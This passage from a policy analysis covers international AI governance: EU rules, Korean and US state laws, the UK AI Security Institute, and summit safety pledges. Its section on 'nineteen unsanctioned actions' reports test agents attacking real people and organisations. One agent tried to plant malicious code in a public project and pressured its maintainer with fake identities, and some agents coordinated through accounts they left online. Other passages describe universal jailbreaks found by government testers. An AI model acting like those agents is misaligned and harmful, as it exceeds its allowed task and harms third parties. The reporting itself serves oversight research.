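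xAI is a better candidate. It published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and missed its own deadline. At the end of July it signed the Code's safety chapter, and on 20 August it published the final version. This is what one would expect to see if the Code had worked. However, critics had spent July attacking xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and California's legislature was about to pass a bill that would make frameworks compulsory.

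These are changes to documents. The Code may also have had effects inside companies that published frameworks don't show, because the public does not see the signatories' reports to the AI Office in full. A company can also easily keep separate documents for different purposes, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published a compliance framework for California's new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

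### Products that came late to Europe

A developer that dislikes a European rule can also withhold its product from Europe or release it there later. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Before restoring access, it added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. It also added a setting that let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training. That setting may be an instance of the Brussels effect, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer it, because business customers were worried about confidential material ending up in a model.

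Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not release it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions. In 2024 Meta withheld the Llama models that can interpret images from companies and individuals based in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU and Britain the following February.

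Not all of these were effects of the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The Italian and Irish regulators were enforcing data protection law. Sora was also late in Britain, where the AI Act does not apply but data protection law closely resembles the EU's. Companies may still have been preparing for the Act. They may also have been lobbying against it, since a delay that annoys European users is a good way to do that.

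OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began to apply, and Europeans got it at the same time as everyone else. The duties did not delay that model, though nobody could enforce them for another year. A late release does not necessarily mean a safer model. When Sora reached Europe late, OpenAI did not announce a different version for that market.

Regulators outside Europe have interrupted services too. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* reports that in February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese app DeepSeek. The app returned in April with a revised privacy policy. The regulator changed how the service handled Koreans' data, while the model's weights remained available for anyone to download.

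### Grok and the sexualised images

In January 2026 several governments acted against Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs inside the social network X. Users had been getting it to undress people in photographs, mostly women and in some cases children, and to post the results in public. India's IT ministry demanded action on 2 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. On 12 January Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

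X first limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user in any country. It also stopped users from generating such images from scratch, but only in countries where the images were illegal.

The announcement contained a worldwide rule and a local one for the same product. X didn't need a second model to apply the local rule; it only had to know where the user was. Location-based filters like this are a serious problem for the view that safety rules must spread worldwide.

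X faced pressure from American officials as well as foreign regulators. California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day of the announcement, and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. The pictures also badly damaged X's reputation. Any of these pressures could have led X to restrict editing worldwide. The local block is much easier to attribute to national laws, because X would hardly have matched the block to those laws for any other reason. Malaysia and Indonesia later restored access, after X described its new safeguards to them.

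All this changed the product, but it is less clear that it changed the model. As Schwab and colleagues point out, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. X announced limits on what users could do with Grok, but no retraining. When Reuters reporters tested Grok some weeks later, it still produced sexualised images of people after the reporters told it that those people did not consent.

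The governments that intervened used their existing laws on platforms and illegal content, and did not need a law about general-purpose models. Half a year later, in response to the scandal, the EU added a ban on AI systems that make such images to the AI Act.

### What other governments have copied

The study by Schwab and colleagues is the best evidence on whether governments copy the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. They kept 101 documents, including statutes, strategies and unpassed bills. Each document had to define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or address risks specific to it.

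The researchers extracted every section of these texts on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, or reporting serious incidents. They used language models to propose most of the codes, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. When a completed search found nothing on one of the four subjects, they recorded the absence as a result. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 absences in total.

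Of the 382 provisions in this count, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Half of the jurisdictions have none.

No other jurisdiction in the sample has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose AI model by name. Governments have instead adopted an older part of the EU's AI Act, which classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use. A rule about hiring software, for example, applies mainly to employers and the firms that sell to them, rather than to frontier developers. Only the EU and South Korea use a compute threshold or an official designation to decide which models are covered. Elsewhere, a model is covered if it fits a written description, usually of what it generates.

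Chile has come closest to copying the EU's AI Act. An expert there told the researchers that the government's AI bill follows the Act closely, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted bills with mandatory duties for developers, but none has passed. Switzerland has hardly any rules of its own for general-purpose AI. An expert reviewer attributed this to the AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders, which lets the Swiss rely on the Act without copying it.

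Ninety of the 136 provisions on evaluation rely on self-assessment, while thirty allow an independent assessor, and some offer a choice. The EU also leaves most of the testing to developers, but this resemblance is weak evidence of European influence, because any government without inspectors would end up with self-assessment on its own. Where the provisions do call for independent checks, the idea mostly comes from financial supervision and data protection.

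The study also records only what rules contain and was not designed to detect copying. Identifying the drafters' sources would require interviews and legislative records. The study's definitions and four subjects come partly from the AI Act, so a document that resembles the Act was more likely to enter the sample. If anything, this should exaggerate European influence, which makes it more significant that the study found no copy of the EU's model category.

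Governments can also influence products through purchasing rules and recommendations. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before release and again after a major update to the model, but it binds only companies that sell to the state. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, with no penalty for those that aren't. An expert interviewed for the study said that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites have since begun to identify themselves as AI, though this is one person's account.

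### South Korea's law and the puzzle of Article 30

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the sample that has imposed binding duties on general-purpose model developers on its own initiative. Its Framework Act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to companies abroad if their AI affects Korean users or the Korean market. Article 32 requires operators of models above the Korean compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report the results to the science ministry. According to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), a foreign company without a Korean office must also appoint a local agent if, for example, it averages more than a million daily users in Korea.

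Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about the Korean Act. They state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But in their chapter on evaluation, they list both Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of the Korean Act as binding provisions that apply to the model developer. They do not explain the discrepancy.

The wording of the Korean Act suggests that AI safety certification is voluntary. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official English list of articles (KLRI, 2026), Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the titles of Articles 31 and 32 begin with "Obligation". *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes much of the law, classes Article 30 as soft law. Under its reading, the minister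 is to help companies that want voluntary certification by giving them information and sometimes money.

The Act does address the companies themselves on this point, but only asks them to try. Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, in *Korea's New AI Law*, quote a clause under which providers of "high-impact" AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance". They cite it as Article 31, but that article is about transparency, and the clause fits Article 30 much better. In the translation published by CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), high-impact AI means AI used in listed fields, such as energy supply, medical devices and loan decisions, so the clause is not aimed at frontier models as such.

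Article 30 is part of a binding law, but its wording only makes a request. Schwab and colleagues recorded a document's legal form separately from the force of its wording, and anything in a statute counts as binding in form, which is probably how Article 30 got onto their list. The abstract is right that the article does not oblige a developer to have a model evaluated.

South Korea still imposes an obligation on developers through Article 32. The study classifies it as risk assessment rather than evaluation, but a developer can hardly assess the risks of a frontier model without testing it.

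Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the EU's maximum is more than 40,000 times as high. The Korean ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. If a company breaches Article 32, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem and can fine it only for ignoring the order. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety is a stronger sanction.

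Analysts disagree about whether South Korea copied the EU. According to an analysis from the law faculty of NYCU in Taiwan, some articles of the Korean Act resemble both the EU's AI Act and Bill C-27, a Canadian bill that never became law. Lee-Makiyama and colleagues call the likeness to the EU superficial and compare the Korean Act to American executive orders. They clearly prefer the lighter approach, and they wrote before the ministry had set the compute threshold. But that threshold, 10²⁶, supports their comparison because it matches the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and is ten times the EU's.

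The Korean Act goes further than the EU's in one respect, since Lee-Makiyama and colleagues note that it has no exemption for scientific research or testing before release. The Commission's case over the July break-ins may fail because of the EU's exemption. If a model escaped from a test and harmed Korean users, a Korean ministry would not face that obstacle, but it could only impose small fines and suspend services.

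### The American state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office under the Code | Company publishes it | Company publishes it |
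| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days or less under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

The state laws mainly require a company to publish how it manages catastrophic risks, and the company can face a penalty if it does not do what it described. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that adds annual independent audits from 2028, which the EU's AI Act does not require of model developers. The EU does, however, give a regulator access to the model and the power to take it off the market.

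Little evidence suggests that the states copied EU law. California ties its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct counterpart in EU law, according to a comparison by Gomez and others that Schwab and colleagues cite. A legislature copying EU law would probably have kept its terms. CERRE describes the California and New York laws as broadly consistent with the Biden administration's approach, which is a more direct precedent than EU law.

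California could have borrowed more from the EU. In August 2025, OpenAI proposed in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code. The final law contains no such clause, though it lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. OpenAI wanted to use one set of papers for both the EU and California, and Christoph's compliance team faces the same choice between shared and separate paperwork. Even if separate paperwork costs little, OpenAI evidently thought it worth avoiding.

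The evidence that the EU borrowed from the United States is stronger. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold. Biden's order set one at the end of October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on theirs about six weeks later. The Code's central requirement, a written framework that links a model's dangerous capabilities to specific safeguards, follows a form that Anthropic introduced as a voluntary policy in 2023 and that its competitors then adopted.

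Some of what looks like European influence on American developers is therefore American practice that the EU has made compulsory. Making it compulsory still matters, because a company can abandon a voluntary policy and a president can cancel an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but compute thresholds remain in force in the EU, South Korea and California.

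## Government testing of frontier models outside the United States

Unlike the EU, South Korea and California, Britain has no law on frontier models. It relies on the AI Security Institute, which tests models with their developers' consent, often before release. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its staff were "not looking into freedom of speech".

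By spring 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), the department that runs it. That is about three times the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts that at one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

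### How a test works

A model that the institute tests before release may still change. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic gave the institute an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved during development. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes Anthropic's terms for outside testers, who reach its models through a programming interface that keeps no record of the questions and answers. A company that kept the questions could train its model to pass the test. The testers then send Anthropic a summary, and Anthropic tries to reproduce the findings and compares them with its own results for the snapshot and the final version.

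When the institute tests what a model is capable of, it can have the developer's safety filters switched off, since a determined criminal might get around them. For cybersecurity, it uses a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that an AI agent has to break into. In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack, in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. One success is enough to show that the model can complete the attack, but with so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

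The result also depends on how much computing power the testers let the model use. In July 2026 the institute warned that tests that use less computing power may make a model look less dangerous than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Other tests leave the safeguards on and measure how hard it is to get past them. The institute's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting around a model's safety rules. Finding one took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

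The institute shares its findings with the developer and with ministers, who sometimes pass them on. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) warned companies that the institute had found the model substantially better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. The public usually learns much less. In January 2026 the government said in a written answer to Parliament that it does not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests. Around the same time, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* found detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

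The developer decides how to respond to the result and may release the model unchanged. Also in January, a parliamentarian asked how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute thought likely to help people develop weapons of mass destruction. In reply, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited procurement law, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and legislation on chemical and biological incidents. Narayan did not name any power to stop the release.

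### What developers changed

The best-documented changes date from 2025. That September, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their voluntary work with the British institute and its American counterpart. Whittaker summarises these accounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

Government testers attacked the filters that screen conversations with Anthropic's strongest models and found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic wrote that it then restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. It did not say in that account whether the British or the American testers found the jailbreak.

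OpenAI was more specific about what the British team contributed. The team tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said that some of these led to engineering fixes and others to further training of its filters.

Most of the evidence for these changes comes from the companies themselves. The AI Security Institute welcomed the two accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, but it has an interest in showing that its work is useful. Still, the accounts are fairly specific, and a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own defences. Both companies also attack their own models, so it is harder to know whether they would have found the same weaknesses without help.

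The changes mostly affected filters and the products around the models. A developer can limit a filter to one country, as X did with Grok, but it would gain little by limiting these fixes to Britain, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can connect from anywhere. The fixes are therefore better evidence of worldwide influence than most of the changes that followed foreign laws.

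There is no public case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of the institute's findings.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one of the institute's tests that went wrong in July 2026. The institute ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges. In ten of the runs, AI agents went beyond the task and took nineteen actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm.

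Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of the unsanctioned actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online for other agents, and later agents found and used them.

Unlike the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, these agents did not break out of their test environment. The institute had given them internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. The institute cannot yet say whether, or when, the agents understood that their targets were real.

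The actions began on 25 July. The institute's security staff noticed them on 28 July, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the runs live, and the institute admits it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and it plans an outside review by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models.

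OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents, so the institute was not unusually careless. But a government that asks for a powerful model with its filters off is asking the developer to trust the government's security, and this incident gave developers less reason to trust it.

### The other institutes

At least ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists China and India among these countries.

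Since 2024 an international network has connected some of these institutes. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain has co-ordinated it since December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The new name presents the network as a scientific project on how to measure AI and omits "safety", a word Britain and the United States had already dropped from the names of their own institutes. Renaming the network probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in.

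In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 in the network's first joint test. A second exercise tested two models in ten languages, and a third, in 2025, tested agents for problems such as leaking sensitive data. The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so no company had to trust several governments with an unreleased model.

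Joint tests help the institutes check whether they get the same result when they measure the same thing. Consistency also matters to developers, and Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between British and American methods. Britain's most practical contribution is Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes use it, including the American one. In April 2026 the British government promised to publish best practice on evaluation at the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

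Japan, Singapore and Canada each have an institute, but none is known for testing unreleased models on Britain's scale. Japan's, founded in February 2024 inside a government technology agency, mainly writes guides for companies on evaluating and attacking their own models. Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University and has led much of the network's testing in languages other than English. Canada's dates from November 2024 and has C$50 million over five years, much of it for research by universities and government laboratories.

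Almost every evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. The EU's AI Office is the main exception.

### How Britain lost access and got it back

On 1 September 2026, five weeks after the institute's accident, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

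On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. An official explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan credited weeks of talks with the American government and the developers, according to The Tribune's report on the speech, *Build machines that serve us*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, roughly the time since the Politico report. The wait for Mythos 5.1 had already lasted almost six weeks, and Narayan did not say whether it was over. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,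 minister says* quotes Narayan as saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The institute was at least as skilled in September as in April, when it tested the first Mythos, but American policy had changed. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects more of this and called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

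### Would legal powers help?

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause dangerous training and stop a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

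While the institute still had its old name, ministers promised to put it on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Neither has become law. Ministers now plan the more limited step of amending a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

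Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defends voluntary testing in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He fears that if Britain forced developers to submit to tests, it could lose access to their models and be left with rules and "no one to regulate".

Britain's record gives this argument some support. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a few organisations to see two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, although EU law had imposed duties on Anthropic for a year. Developers also get useful work in return for access. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says the British institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

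But the comparison with the EU is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Commission has had the power to compel access only since August. Britain is also a close intelligence partner of the United States, so its early access may be due as much to that alliance as to the institute's skill.

Reynolds's fear also looks exaggerated for released models, since OpenAI and Anthropic still sell theirs in the EU despite its binding duties. The fear is more plausible for unreleased models. Britain could require a model to be tested before it is sold there, but if the US government told the developer not to hand the model over, Britain could only block its sale in Britain.

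A power to stop a release would fill a different gap, because Britain can currently do little even when it has tested a model and found it dangerous. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow law on frontier safety but warns that turning the government's testing institute into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The MPs' plan for a separate regulator partly meets that objection. But the regulator would need the testing institute's findings to make its decisions, and developers who knew this might share less with the testing institute unless the law also required them to provide access.

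## Summit pledges, the G7 and agreements among groups of states

Britain's access to unreleased models began with a non-binding pledge. In November 2023, at a summit of governments and AI companies hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute gained regular access later.

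A pledge like this carries no penalty, so it has to work indirectly. A government holds a public event where refusing to sign would make a company look bad, and sets a deadline for signatories to publish something. Outsiders can then compare what the companies publish and embarrass those that publish nothing. Legislators may later make the practice compulsory, and they meet less resistance if most companies already follow it. Schwab and colleagues cite an account by Hodes, who calls this "convergence through practice" and thinks it more realistic than a formal agreement among states.

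### What the companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China joined later.

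Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company that signed agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. Each also agreed to assess its models' risks, including before release, and to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

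The text also says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company may change its approach as the science develops, but it has to tell the public and give its reasons.

### Who published, and when

The French summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that had not published a framework.

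| First published | Signatories |
| --- | --- |
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| 3 to 11 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Cohere |
| 17 February 2025 | Nvidia |
| Related documents only | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by September 2026 | Mistral, Z.ai, 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute |

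Six companies from three countries published frameworks within nine days, just as the pledge's deadline arrived. No law then required a framework, and it is hard to think of another reason for the timing. Some of the six might have published eventually without the pledge, but the summit almost certainly determined when they did. This is some of the clearest evidence that an international forum changed what frontier developers do.

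The Seoul commitments themselves drew on the three company frameworks that already existed, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Britain and South Korea then got other companies to adopt frameworks of their own.

Signing made no visible difference in China. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, haven't published one either. Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, so it could have one that the public has not seen.

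### What the frameworks are worth

A week after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, judged that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every component of the pledge. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published a document. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies received an F.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks in more detail, scoring them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore cannot be attributed to holding a young industry to the standards of older ones.

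The thresholds were especially weak. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. An outsider can't tell when a model has crossed a line drawn in those terms, which is what the Seoul text was supposed to make possible. (The scores are for documents. A company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires, or less.)

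By July 2026 the more serious problem was that companies were withdrawing their promises. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The Seoul text's central promise not to develop or release a model has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on.

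The institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C-plus, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk and that several of its graders share that concern. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

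The retreat does not only show up in the grades, however. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of the frameworks and found 306 that had changed in substance. Of these, 230 (75 percent) had become weaker, disappeared, or moved to a companion document or a non-binding section. The companies also added 173 new commitments. The pattern varies a good deal between companies:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
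| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

In these counts, dropping a pause weighs the same as dropping a footnote about training staff, so they can't show how much safety a company gave up. Language models also did much of the coding, and no second human independently checked Zhu's work. Two other language models recoded a sample and again classed most changes as weakenings.

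Zhu mainly examined whether a reader could learn about the changes from the developer's own account of them. In revisions that came with an account, 64 percent of the changes could be learned from it only in part or not at all. Google DeepMind, for instance, used to define one threshold by a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had sharpened its definitions. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a new file under the same version number. The new text no longer covered models that match the frontier, only those that exceed it.

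xAI published no explanation at all for any of its four revisions, in plain breach of its promise at Seoul to give reasons. But nobody was in a position to rule on the breach. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this a general criticism of such pledges: laboratories revise them unilaterally, and there is no forum before which they must justify their decisions.

### From pledge to statute

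In 2025 California's legislature turned part of the practice into law. In a finding attached to Senate Bill 53 and reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the legislature called frameworks an "industry best practice" of the major developers. It said reporting had to become mandatory because not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

The finding credits the companies and does not mention Seoul. But the number of Seoul signatories with frameworks rose from three before the summit to twelve when the bill passed. This increase probably made it easier for legislators to describe frameworks as normal and harder for companies to call them unworkable. The EU's Code of Practice had included a similar requirement two months earlier.

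California can fine a company that violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to make fewer promises, but Zhu's figures don't show that the law has had this effect. Weakenings made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments in three revisions before the law took effect and 72 percent in five revisions afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to settle the question.

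California now requires companies to publish a justification for revisions within thirty days, and signatories of the EU Code must send the AI Office the new version with a changelog within five business days. A company can meet either requirement with a general remark that it simplified its procedures. Zhu therefore proposes that companies list every substantive change and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. This would take little work, since a marked-up copy of the old text would be enough, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions.

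The pledge to pause has fared worse than the pledge to publish safety plans. California's law requires a developer to disclose what it would do about a dangerous model, but does not require it to pause.

### Paris and after

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration, according to Total Telecom. The declaration acknowledged that humans might lose control of advanced AI.

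At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued their own declaration, which China did not sign. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also set out to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. These would have given companies a common standard in place of a dozen private ones, but the Paris summit produced no such thresholds.

France called its event the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and public-interest uses of AI. About sixty countries, this time including China, signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

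Their reasons were nearly opposite. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The Trump administration disliked the statement's direction, and Vice-President JD Vance used his speech at the summit to warn against "excessive regulation" of AI.

Six companies rushed to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit, although its host had mostly moved on to other subjects. Neither that summit nor the one in New Delhi in February 2026, where safety was one topic among many, set developers a comparable deadline.

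Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the expected cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The government wants partnerships and "joint approaches" that outlast the summit, but has not announced a new pledge for developers. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

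### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, and the review has continued despite the summits' change of agenda. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

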